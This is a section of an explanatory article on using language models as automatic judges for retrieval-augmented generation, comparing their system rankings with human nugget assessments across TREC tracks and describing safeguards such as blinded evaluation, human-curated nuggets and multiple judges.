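Human assessment is expensive. Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Auto-Judge* that a large campaign such as TREC easily costs tens of thousands of dollars. Pradeep and colleagues argue that automatic nugget scores can be a good substitute when the goal is to rank systems. They tested this in the TREC 2024 RAG track by comparing automatic scores with those from NIST assessors, who wrote or edited nuggets and matched them to answers by hand. The queries came from recent Bing searches, which lowered the risk that the language models had already seen human judgements for them.

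The automatic and human rankings agreed strongly. Li and colleagues cite a tau of 0.87, which means the two rankings ordered about 6.5% of system pairs differently. Agreement was stronger when people wrote the nuggets and only the matching was automatic. The language model was stricter than the assessors about whether an answer contained a nugget, but this doesn't change the ranking if it affects all systems equally.

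Agreement was weaker on single topics, and Pradeep and colleagues say the method needs more work before it can reliably diagnose where a system fails. As with the experts' rankings of research reports, scoring errors partly average out over a whole system but not for a single answer.

Later results are less favourable. On RAGTIME, Li and colleagues compared automatic scoring with fully human scoring and got a tau of 0.58 when people had written the nuggets and 0.51 when Claude had. The figures for NeuCLIR were 0.63 and 0.59. Replacing the human nuggets therefore reduced agreement only slightly, and most of the disagreement was already present when a language model matched answers to human-written nuggets. Many of the RAGTIME entries were variants of the same few systems, which may make their exact order hard to reproduce. The judge also isn't entirely stable. An earlier study had found 0.73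 for the NeuCLIR comparison that later gave 0.63, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference to random variation in the model's output and stricter versions of Auto-ARGUE.

These findings are compatible with those of Clarke and Dietz. High agreement in 2024 shows that the judge worked for most of that year's systems, few of which contained a similar judge. It is weak evidence that the judge works for later systems whose developers have used it to improve them.

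### Keeping the evaluation independent

The most direct safeguard is to keep the nuggets and prompts secret. Dietz and colleagues recommend blinded evaluation, in which researchers submit their work to a platform that scores it without revealing the test material. This prevents leaks, but people can still guess what the nuggets and prompts contain. Researchers also can't examine why an answer lost points, because they can't see the nuggets.

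Another option is to have people decide what matters. Approving a language model's suggestions takes less work than writing nuggets, but people under time pressure tend to accept what they are shown. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) presents a tool in which the expert first reads anonymised answers, highlights important information and adds notes, such as one about avocado demand and crime in Mexico. The language model then turns the notes into a question and shows which answers would match it.

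The expert also sorts the nuggets into "must have", "should have" and "avoid". An answer that contains an "avoid" nugget gets a lower score, whereas a score based only on recall doesn't penalize known errors. The tool is a prototype, and Dietz doesn't report an experiment on whether it improves rankings. Because the expert starts from the systems' answers, a fact that every system missed could easily be missing from the list too.

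Using several judges makes it harder for one trick to satisfy them all. *Crucible @ Rag4Reports* recommends multiple independent signals and human oversight. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes an evaluation in separate layers, including relevance, completeness and attribution.

The Rag4Reports competition shows why a single score can be misleading. It also asked participants to build judges, and compared their rankings with a reference ranking based on the assessors' nuggets. Tran, McCarthy and colleagues report in *UNH @ Rag4Reports* that their best judge came first among the submissions with a tau of 0.56, though the organisers' Auto-ARGUE reached 0.64. Their judge is a small model that checks only whether the first cited document supports each sentence, without being given the question. It did well because the official score gives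 great weight to citations. In development tests, this judge agreed poorly with a ranking by nugget coverage (0.25). A judge that used a five-item checklist agreed well with that ranking (0.67) but not at all with one by citation support (−0.05).

TREC Auto-Judge is a new track that tests such judges on several tasks, using anonymised answers and withholding the human results. Its organisers, who include Farzi and colleagues, have published first results for some simple judges on 2025 data. The table gives the tau between these judges' rankings and the official ones.

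| Judge | RAG, vital nuggets | RAGTIME, nugget coverage | DRAGUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Formula without a language model | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

On DRAGUN, where systems help readers assess whether a news article is trustworthy, the formula did better than either language model. The formula's score depends mostly on how closely an answer's words match the query, so an answer that repeated the question would probably do very well. The RAGTIME figures need some caution because the official scores came from Auto-ARGUE, which itself uses a Llama model. On the RAG track, agreement for the two language models dropped to between 0.21 and 0.33 when Farzi and colleagues gave more weight to the top of the ranking.

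The track's first full round is still under way. The organisers released the test data on 26 August 2026 and extended the deadline to 14 October. They will compare the judges with human assessments after the TREC 2026 conference.
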